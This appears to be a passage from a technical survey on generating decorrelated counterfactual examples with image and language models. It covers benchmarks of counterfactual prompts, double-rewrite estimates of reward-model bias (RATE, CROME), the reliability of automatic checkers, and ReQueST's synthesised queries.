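*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested a wider range of difficult requests, also in October 2026. One of its nine categories consists of *counterfactual* prompts, which contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. A picture passes only if it meets every condition of the prompt. The table shows some of the results for this category.

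| System | Counterfactual prompts passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 38.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 24.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0% |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 6.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% |

Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are hard for current models, so these rates are far below what a user would see on ordinary unusual requests. The comparison between systems is more informative. The pass rate of OpenAI's image models rose from 7.0% to 23.0% over four releases, while the older models that most research uses had pass rates near zero. Results from FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3 are therefore a poor indication of what the best systems can do.

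Success with one correlation doesn't predict success with another. Sunburst, the version of GPT-Image-2.5 in this test, had drawn all of Cazzaniga's clocks correctly. Nano Banana Pro did better than Sunburst on counterfactual prompts, but its clocks were often wrong even with the drawing. Someone who needs a particular decorrelated example is therefore better off trying several models on it than relying on a general ranking.

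Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol also raised GPT-Image-2.5's result by 10 points, but using a smaller model designed for rewriting prompts lowered it slightly, to 21.3%. The benefit probably comes from working out what the picture should contain, as in stage-aware prompting, rather than from longer prompts.

The best result came from GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture. A program can set colour and shape separately, which completely removes the difficulty of producing a blue square. However, the pictures scored 4.61 out of 10 for visual quality, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5, and it is hard to produce a convincing photograph of a bird with code.

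These tests are slightly out of date for OpenAI's models, because *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a successor on November 4 that neither test covers. But reverting to the familiar picture remains a common failure. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual prompts, the instructions for the automatic judge warn that models often draw a normal object instead of the requested one.

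The wording of a request can affect whether a model produces an unusual combination. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), points out that training data almost never contain explicit negations. People caption a picture with what is in it, so a model has few chances to learn what "without snow" means. Asking for a polar bear in a desert is therefore probably safer than asking for a polar bear without snow. The survey also concludes that larger models alone won't solve such problems. Recent gains on counterfactual prompts show that progress hasn't stopped, but they don't refute this conclusion, because developers change much more than size between releases.

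### Filling missing combinations for a classifier

A large image model can also generate many examples of the missing combinations, and a classifier trained on them should rely less on the proxy. The celebrity experiment with CoInD is encouraging because the classifier trained on generated pictures had higher worst-group accuracy than those trained on real ones. But the only part of that generator that came from a large text-to-image model was its compression program.

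The usefulness of a pretrained generator depends heavily on what its failures look like. Suppose a dataset contains 500 polar bears in snow and 500 camels in sand, and someone requests 200 images of polar bears in sand. The generator gets 80 right. If the other 120 show polar bears in snow, their labels are still correct, and they only add more examples of the existing correlation. About 11% of the polar bears in the combined dataset are then in sand. A share of about this size was enough in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze games, although photographs may need a different one.

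The outcome is worse if the generator keeps the sand and draws 120 camels. They enter the dataset labelled "polar bear", so 120 of its 620 camels are mislabelled. Kang and colleagues' video models, which kept an object's colour and changed its shape, made this kind of error when colour was the proxy. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the failures before using the requested labels, or discard the pictures that don't match.

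Adding generated pictures to only one combination causes a further problem. If every picture of a polar bear on sand is generated and all the other pictures are real photographs, the classifier can recognise the new group by traces of the generator and still treat sand as a sign of camels in real photographs. The celebrity experiment avoided this by generating pictures of all four combinations.

More attractive pictures don't necessarily make better training data. Classifiers trained only on generated pictures have tended to do worse on real photographs when the pictures came from newer text-to-image models, because those models produce a narrower range of polished images. A classifier also needs dull and badly lit pictures, whereas a person answering a single question needs only one clear picture.

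## Language models that rewrite text one property at a time

Text has concepts and proxies too. People who compare two chatbot answers often prefer the more thorough one, which tends to be longer. A *reward model* learns from such comparisons to score answers, and developers use its scores in place of human judgments when they train a language model. The reward model may learn to reward length, the proxy, instead of thoroughness. Decorrelated examples would be long answers that cover little and short answers that cover everything.

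A language model can produce decorrelated examples by rewriting an existing answer with one property changed. Like a large text-to-image model, it has learned from far more than the correlated data, so the circularity argument's second premise is false here too. But the model may also change properties it wasn't asked to change.

### Why other properties change too

A language model asked to make the notice "The bridge is shut, so take the ferry" more formal might well write "Please be advised that the bridge is currently closed and that passengers are requested to use the ferry." The notice grew from 8 words to 18, although the request didn't mention length and a formal version can still have 8 words: "The bridge is closed; kindly use the ferry." A language model writes word by word, favouring words that are probable given the request and the text so far. Formal notices are usually long,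 and an opening like "Please be advised that" leads into a long sentence. The model fills in whatever the request leaves open using correlations in its training text, as image models do when a label omits an attribute.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such side effects with formulas that score a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of words and length from 0 to 1. Their difficulty score depends on the length of words and sentences, and their formality score on the mix of parts of speech, so a writer can change one without the other. But when asked only to make texts harder to read, the language model Llama 3.3 70B tended to make them more formal too. The median distance between the requested and actual scores was 0.404 for requests that followed the usual correlation, such as "harder and more formal", and 0.535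 for requests that went against it, such as "harder but less formal".

Telling the model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem, but picking the best of several drafts worked better. With four drafts, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched the requests more closely than any model in the study did with one draft. It could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did.

Chang and colleagues also trained the small model to follow requests about difficulty and formality more closely. Its average distance from the target fell from 0.300 to 0.119. It also no longer had more side effects on requests that went against the correlation than on requests that followed it, mostly because side effects on the latter increased. The original model had an unfair advantage on this measure because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which counted as having no side effects.

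Changing a model's internal representation instead of its instructions also causes unintended changes to the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) found considerable side effects from common methods of this kind. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a case in which changing a person's gender in a biography could also change their profession.

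Some properties can't be changed alone, even in principle. For example, adding detail to an answer makes it longer unless something else is lost. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the link between length and reward as a sign of real information rather than a false proxy.

### Rewriting twice

Imperfect rewrites can still be useful if their errors cancel. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how much a reward model responds to a property such as length or sentiment. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would mix the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with it. Comparing each answer with a rewritten version is better, but the rewriter also makes unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos even when told to change only the requested property.

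RATE rewrites each answer twice, first to change the property and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Write R(y) for the score of answer y, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite in which the property is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For an answer that has the property, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For an answer without it, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

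The average of δ over all the answers estimates the property's effect on the score.

The researchers tested this on film reviews by estimating how much starting with a vowel changes a review's score. The effect should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again, but still had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the number of typos increased, while the other two methods' estimates moved further from zero.

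RATE's estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's unrequested changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The unrequested changes then have the same expected effect on both rewrites' scores, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient rather than necessary.

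Typo correction satisfies the condition about direction because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it rewrites the text, but a proxy that changes with the property violates it. Suppose a rewriter lengthens the bridge notice to 18 words to make it formal and shortens it to 8 to make it casual. A reward model that gives 0.1 points per word and ignores formality would then seem to give 1.0 point for formality. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimate changes as the correlation in the test data changes, but that wouldn't reveal this error because the rewriter would add about the same bias at each level of correlation. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common.

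In another test with stronger correlation, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated how length affected the classifier's score. In the most extreme version of the data, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, as it should. GPT-4o could evidently write short positive reviews and long negative ones, but its own training text was not fully correlated in this way.

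The correction can be large for real reward models. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with scores for the original and both rewrites. The average estimated effect of making an answer longer is an increase of 0.019 using single rewrites, but only 0.002 using double rewrites. The original answers scored between about 0.08 and 0.14, so 0.019 would be a substantial effect. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the full results point the same way. Across several leading reward models, comparing average scores gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed preference for long answers may come mainly from how people measured it.

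A second rewrite can't restore information that the first one removed. One answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o's less helpful version was "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o rewrote that to be helpful again, it produced a question about what the user wanted to know about pills. The original scored 0.164, the less helpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040, so comparing the two rewrites in this example suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the score.

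### Training a reward model on edited answers

Training on edited answers can also teach a reward model to ignore a proxy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes CROME, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to ordinary preference data.

To make the *causal* pairs, a language model lists the properties that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, and the better version gets the higher label. To make the *neutral* pairs, the method places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, it might take a correct explanation of rainbows and a version with a mistake in it, and present both as answers to a question about bicycle repair. Neither helps, so any difference in length or style should earn nothing. If Δ is the difference between the two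 scores, the loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when Δ = 0.

With the neutral pairs, nobody has to name the proxy, unlike in CoInD, the diffusion method that penalizes dependence between labelled attributes. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, putting both versions under an unrelated question trains the reward model not to reward the extra length there. However, a reward model could satisfy both kinds of pairs by rewarding length only in answers that are on topic.

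In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose which properties to treat as causes of quality, so the trained model inherits Gemini's choices. That is reasonable for factual accuracy but doesn't help when the question is which of two properties a person cares about. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that such training can recover the true causes of reward under idealised conditions. One condition is that changing a cause of quality doesn't affect the other properties, although they acknowledge that real rewrites can change those too.

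They tested CROME on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between answers, and reWordBench, which alters such comparisons in 23 ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME raised accuracy on reWordBench by up to 9.1% and did better on 21 of the 23 alterations. The next table shows a version in which a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the causes and wrote the edits. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

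| Training of the reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Part of CROME's lead on altered text comes from its higher overall accuracy. With Gemini as the editor, CROME's accuracy fell by 19.8% between the two benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for RRM. The method therefore made the reward model more robust, but by less than the reWordBench scores alone suggest.

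In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five proxies they chose themselves: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these properties, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per property. Preference models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers then had GPT-4o add a proxy to answers that people had already rejected, and trained reward models to keep rejecting the altered answers. Disagreement fell to 32.5%.

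Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected. In the original training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. People sometimes want a list, but the training always placed it in the losing answer.

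### Properties that the edits leave alone

Before language models could edit text reliably, researchers paid people to do it. In one common task, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Workers made small edits that changed the correct answer, and researchers hoped that a classifier trained on the edited examples would learn which words mattered. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that these examples gave no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data and made classifiers somewhat less robust.

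Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how editing one property of a sentence can make another property look irrelevant when it does affect the label. Suppose a text says that two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating" follows from it, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make the sentence false. The word "two" now appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so a classifier that counts words learns to ignore it and can't tell that "The three children are eating" is false.

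The paper also analyses a simple linear model in which several features determine the right answer and others are proxies. Training on edits that change only some of the determining features can be worse than training without edits. Under the model's assumptions, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total signal, measured as a squared length. In an experiment with 1,400 examples per training set, a classifier trained on edits that only inserted words reached 67.8% accuracy on examples with replaced words, compared with 75.2% after training on ordinary data.

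Edits can also strengthen an existing proxy. In the original data, sentences with "no" or "not" were more likely to contradict the text. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a sentence false, and the correlation was stronger in the edited data. On sentences where relying on negation words leads to the wrong answer, accuracy was 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training on the edited data. Using more kinds of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) likewise found that looser edits by a language model mostly worked better than people's minimal edits on unfamiliar data.

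The same risk applies to reward models that rely on several proxies. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that long answers from language models tend to be more flattering, and warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another. Editing only length may leave flattery as closely linked to approval as before.

### Results with a stronger editor

More recent work shows how well a capable language model can edit text when the proxy is known, in this case gender. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, trained language models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, one occupation was 95% male and the other 95% female, and the test data reversed this pattern. Claude Opus edited each biography so that the classifier could judge a male and a female version, and the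 method combined the two predictions.

The researchers explain why this works with the log-odds of the classifier's prediction. If occupation and gender affect the text separately, the log-odds for a biography with gender s are

logit(prediction) = logit(prediction without gender) + λ(s)

where λ(s) is the log of how common gender s was in one occupation divided by how common it was in the other. With a 95% correlation, λ is about +2.9 for one gender and −2.9 for the other. When everyone gets both versions, everyone gets both shifts, so gender no longer affects the ranking.

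Ranking accuracy is how often a person from one occupation correctly scored above a person from the other. It was 27.1% without the edits, 91.3% with a plain average of the two predictions, and 93.0% with an average weighted by how probable each version was. Training on balanced data gave 93.8%. Claude's edits must have preserved most of the information about occupation for the ranking to recover so well.

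The theory requires every combination of gender and occupation to occur in the classifier's training data. Under full correlation, λ would be infinite, and gender alone would determine each prediction. The two versions would then show that the classifier uses gender, but averaging them couldn't supply what the classifier never learned about occupation.

### How text differs from images

A precise request, such as "Make this formal in no more than eight words", leaves the model little room to add length, and a program can count the words. Ordinary language also contains many unusual combinations, such as road signs that are both formal and short. Some edits are simple enough to make without a model. In another of Matton and colleagues' experiments, a fixed rule inserted the user's opinion of a maths solution and left everything else unchanged.

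Mistakes are harder to see in text than in pictures of colored shapes, because a paragraph can gain a claim or lose a qualification without looking wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate extra length with a short answer about exercise and a wordier version. The wordier version also mentions jogging, cortisol and exercising for at least 30 minutes a day, so it has more facts and jargon. A person who prefers it may not be responding to its length.

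The property being changed may also not apply to the text. When Reber and colleagues had a language model change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a property applies to an answer and finds the relevant passage before rewriting it.

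Despite these differences, the same procedure can work for both text and images. *RePair* (2026) generates several candidate edits, using a language model for text and a diffusion model for images, and selects one.

How accurate an edit must be depends on its use. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to correct the biases of language models that act as judges. It separates the intended change from accidental changes to the concept and to other properties. Because its analysis combines many pairs, the accidental changes need only be small compared with the intended one. But when a person answers a question about a single pair, one unnoticed change could decide the answer.

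## Checking whether a generated example shows what was requested

When a generator draws a blue square in only a few of its attempts, researchers have to pick out the successes. They can't look at every picture when there are thousands, so they often have another model check them. But if the checker learned from the same correlated data as the generator, the process is circular again, because the checker may also fail to separate color from shape.

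### A checker trained on the correlated data

Suppose someone trains one classifier for shape and another for colour on 500 red squares and 500 blue circles. Because each colour always appears with the same shape, the shape classifier could rely on colour, or the colour classifier on shape, without making any mistakes on these pictures. A generated picture passes as a "blue square" if the shape classifier outputs "square" and the colour classifier outputs "blue".

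| Shape classifier relies on | Colour classifier relies on | What passes as a "blue square" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | Blue squares |
| Colour | Colour | Nothing |
| Shape | Shape | Nothing |
| Colour | Shape | Red circles |

All four pairs of classifiers get every picture right in the training set and in a held-out set with the same correlation, so an ordinary accuracy test can't identify the good pair.

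Both could realistically rely on colour, since all 100 of Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers did so when they weren't rewarded for disagreeing. A shape checker that relies on colour would reject every blue square, and its user might wrongly conclude that the generator can't draw them.

Checking only the concept can lead to wrong approvals and rejections. Suppose the user asks for squares in various colours and keeps whatever the shape classifier labels as a square. If the classifier relies on red to identify squares, the user keeps red circles and discards the blue squares they need.

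A classifier trained on partially correlated data is a safer checker. If the training pictures include red circles as well as red squares and blue circles, colour alone no longer predicts shape. A classifier that fits these data will detect when a generator asked for a blue square produces one of those three combinations instead. However, the data don't determine how it classifies a blue square, so it may still reject correct examples.

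A user who knows the proxy can sometimes remove it before the check. For example, a classifier trained and tested on black silhouettes can't rely on colour, so it can learn to recognise shape even from pictures in which shape and colour were fully correlated. This works only if removing the proxy leaves the concept intact.

### How the experiments checked their pictures

The main experiments on generators mostly avoided the problem by using information that the generator didn't have.

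| Experiment | Checker | What a reliable checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues, coloured shapes | Near-perfect classifier | Pictures of all 81 combinations |
| Gaudi and colleagues, digits and faces | Attribute classifiers | Labelled pictures in which the attributes vary separately |
| Sethi and colleagues, simple shapes | Geometric rules | A formula for each attribute, and simple pictures |
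| *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, unusual scenes | Vision-language models | Broad training on other data |

These are reasonable ways to study generators, but in the ambiguous situation, both the near-perfect classifier and reliable attribute classifiers would have to be trained on other data.

Even a good classifier can be a poor way to find rare successes. In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, the classifier for blond hair was right about 95.1% of the time. Suppose a checker is right 95% of the time about both successes and failures, and 50 of 1,000 generated pictures are successes. It approves about 48 of the successes, but also about 48 of the 950 failures, so half of the approved pictures are wrong. In general, the share of approved pictures that are successes is

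qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

where q is the generator's success rate, a is the share of successes that pass and b is the share of failures that pass. When successes are rare, even a small b does a lot of damage.

### Word pairs and recognition in CLIP

A checker trained on other data may avoid the circularity, and so may a broadly trained generator. CLIP can serve as a checker because it scores how well a picture fits a caption. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested how well CLIP recognises objects in unusual combinations.

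They measured how strongly two words go together by their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If two words each occur in 1% of captions and are unrelated, they should occur together in about 0.01%, which gives a PMI of 0. If they occur together in 0.1%, the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3, and if they occur together in 0.001%, it is about −2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, which CLIP recognises less well anyway.

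Qu and Xie calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) from the captions of LAION-400M. They chose 200,000 word pairs in which one word named a class from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, such as one about butter melting on a music speaker, and FLUX.1 generated an image from it. They then tested whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object in each image.

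The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must describe averages over many pictures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of about 30%. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four versions of CLIP to 13.4 for the largest.

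The same objection applies to this test as to other uses of generated pictures. If FLUX.1 left out the ImageNet object more often when the pair was unusual, CLIP would seem worse than it is. Qu and Xie acknowledge this possibility. Their other experiment is less vulnerable because it pasted a small generated object onto real photographs of the ImageNet objects. In that experiment, the correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points.

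Fine-tuning CLIP on pasted pictures reduced the gap to 1 point on new pasted pictures but barely changed it on fully generated ones. Training a checker on one kind of unusual picture may therefore not improve its accuracy on another.

The effect persists in larger models built on CLIP. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. On two standard sets of open-ended questions, its accuracy was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely appeared together (the correlations were 0.70 and 0.62). A version built on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different collection, had gaps of 10 and 13 points. Web collections apparently share many correlations, so a second checker may repeat the first one's mistakes.

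LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question usually appeared together. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias toward "yes" regardless of the picture. But they measured it on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so better recognition would also have produced more "yes" answers.

### Vision-language models and altered pictures

Many newer checkers are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Three benchmarks test whether they describe what a picture shows or what is usually true:

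- Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added legs to animals and stripes to logos, and altered flags, game boards and optical illusions.
- Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, altered objects, clothing and medical scans. Their main questions remind the model of the usual fact first, which makes the test harder.
- Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears.

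| Models | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2025 (Vo and colleagues) | 100% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 (Sun and colleagues) | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Sun and colleagues) | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Average of 16 models (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 96.9% | 47.5% |

In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures gave the usual number, so most errors were not random miscounts. Models made this error more often when parts were removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts were added (22% to 36%). This matters because a request for the concept without its proxy often requires something to be missing, such as the wall beside a coin.

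The models seem to encode more information about a picture than they use in their answers. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could get the leg count right 95.26% of the time from the models' internal representations of the pictures. But when they asked the models whether an altered animal, logo or other subject was the ordinary version, the models were right only 25.11% of the time.

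Such errors mainly cause a checker to reject examples that match the request. If someone requests a three-legged dog and gets one, a checker that mistakenly counts four legs will discard it. If the generator draws an ordinary dog instead, the same checker will correctly discard that too.

A checker can also wrongly approve an image, especially if it is told what to look for. In preliminary tests for *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave high scores to some ordinary-looking pictures when the prompt had asked for something unusual, so the researchers instructed it to look for flaws. Another precaution would be to ask the checker how many legs a pictured dog has, without mentioning the request, and have a program compare its answer with the number requested.

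Other changes to the procedure have helped somewhat:

- Warning the models that pictures might be altered raised Alzahrani and colleagues' average from 49.5% to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped by the same amount.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.
- Removing the background raised accuracy in Vo and colleagues' test from 17.1% to 38.1%.
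- Cropped and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Sun and colleagues' test, but didn't reliably help the open models.

None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main test. Current checkers may therefore do better, but a user should test them on altered pictures before relying on them.

### Agreement between judges and people

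Those benchmarks target a known weakness, and agreement with people can be much higher on a broader set of questions. Hu and colleagues had three people answer each of 365 questions about generated pictures. The pass-or-fail results of their automatic procedure matched the majority's in 95.3% of cases. Agreement also depends on the procedure. On 117 questions that required the model to locate evidence in the picture, simply asking it for the answer produced only 68.4% agreement.

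*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* reports agreement separately for ordinary and unusual requests. Two people and two vision-language models scored 1,000 pictures, and the researchers sorted the scores into five levels. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Larger differences in score lower the agreement value more. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.85. The table shows how well each model agreed with the average of their scores.

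| Request | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 0.705 | 0.766 |
| Unusual scene, described in full | 0.577 | 0.696 |
| Unusual scene, left for the generator to work out | 0.698 | 0.697 |

Both models agreed less with people about unusual scenes, although Gemini's drop was tiny when the prompt didn't specify the result. Gemini's agreement also depended on the generator: it was 0.835 for Nano Banana Pro, from the same family of models, and 0.584 for FLUX.2. A judge that works well on one generator's pictures may therefore work less well on another's.

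In the same study, ten image models drew 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, and Qwen3-VL gave the images average scores between 0.80 and 0.90 out of 1. Common pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.99. The models seem to draw most rare pairs fairly well, but the check of Qwen3-VL against human scores used other prompts, so its accuracy on these pairs is uncertain.

Checking errors matter less when comparing generators, because many of these errors average out across examples. *GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, concludes that a model can judge overall performance but shouldn't fully replace people, since ambiguous cases still need manual review. A user who wants one decorrelated example has a harder problem, because they have to rely on a single verdict.

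### Measuring by rule and looking by eye

Geometric rules don't learn from examples, so they can't pick up the correlation. To check a circle's size, for instance, Sethi and colleagues' program separates the object from the background, measures its area A and calculates the radius as √(A/π). It then draws a circle of the requested size and checks that the area shared by the circle and the object is at least 90% of the area they cover together.

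Such rules are extremely reliable on simple pictures but hard to extend. The program's usual way of finding the object failed on textured backgrounds, so the researchers replaced it with one based on how vivid the colours were. Applying rules to the output of a trained object detector is more flexible. *GenEval* (2023) did this and agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. But a detector can reintroduce learned correlations.

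People are usually the best checkers of unusual pictures. In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, the majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of altered pictures, even though each person saw a picture for only a few seconds. But a quick look isn't always enough, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. X-rays and other specialised pictures also need experts to check them.

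Researchers who build collections of unusual pictures still rely on people to check them. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), five experts reviewed generated pictures and removed those that didn't match their captions. Vo and colleagues also reviewed their pictures by hand. When they asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, the generator often drew the usual four.

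An automatic checker can reduce the number of pictures that people have to inspect. In the example with 50 successes among 1,000 pictures, a person could find about 48 successes by inspecting only the 95 or so approved pictures. Inspecting a random sample of the rejected pictures would also be wise, in case the checker relies on the proxy and has discarded the examples the user wants.

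## Using generated examples to ask people which goal they mean

A person checking a generated picture can label it at the same time, and the label may reveal which goal they have in mind. A *disambiguating query* is an example shown because the candidate goals imply different labels for it. Reddy and colleagues developed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") to generate such queries for reinforcement learning agents.

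The ReQueST paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading toward some people and the driver can divert it to another track. One driver wants as few deaths as possible, and another refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train. Both make the same choice when either track is empty or when the current track has fewer people on it. They differ only when there are people on the other track and even more on the current one. Ordinary data may contain no such case, so ReQueST generates one to ask people about.

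### How ReQueST works

The method has five steps:

1. The agent takes random actions in its training environment. The recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) train a generative model, which has one part for starting states and another, the *dynamics model*, for predicting what follows each action.
2. A search finds a hypothetical trajectory whose labels would be informative.
3. The user labels each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
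4. The labels train several reward models, together called an ensemble. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
5. The agent plans its actions with the dynamics model and the learned reward.

The generative model gives a trajectory τ with states s and actions a the probability

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The search in step 2 maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

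Here J is an *acquisition function*, which estimates how useful the labels would be. The second term keeps trajectories plausible, and λ sets its weight. Ideally J would measure how much the labels improve the agent where people will use it. That is too hard to compute, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate a separate query for each.

| Acquisition function | What the query shows | Purpose |
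|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Steps on which the reward models disagree | Resolve the disagreement |
| High predicted reward | Behaviour that the ensemble scores highest | Catch undeserved high scores |
| Low predicted reward | Behaviour that the ensemble scores lowest | Collect examples of unsafe states |
| Novelty | States unlike those already labelled | Cover more situations |

For a single step, the uncertainty function is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each of the m reward models' predictions pᵢ and their mean p̄:

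J_u = (1/m) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

If every reward model is equally likely to be right, J_u equals the information a label would give about which one is right. For example, if half the models are certain that a step is good and the other half are certain that it is neutral, J_u is log 2, which is about 0.69 in natural units, or one bit.

### What the experiments tested

Reddy and colleagues tried ReQueST on three tasks, with programs that knew the right answers in place of users:

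- In digit recognition, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4.
- In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test.
- In a car racing game, the agent saw only images and had to stay on the road.

ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of baselines that used queries about real behaviour in the training environment. In the navigation task, its reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The baseline agents never succeeded in the test and had a failure rate of 75%, because their training trajectories rarely came near the trap.

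The queries with high predicted reward also exposed a mistake in the reward model. Early in the navigation task, it wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal was good. The queries therefore showed places beyond the goal, and the "neutral" labels corrected the prediction.

ReQueST also needed fewer labels than random sampling from the same generative model. But when the digit and navigation tests used the training environment, it did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, so hypothetical examples are useful mainly when the real ones leave something out.

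These experiments provide little evidence about the circularity argument. The digit generator had trained on pictures of all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand, and a query could place the agent anywhere. In the racing game, training and test episodes started in the same way. ReQueST was therefore good at finding informative examples that its generator could already produce, but nobody tested it on combinations missing from the generator's data.

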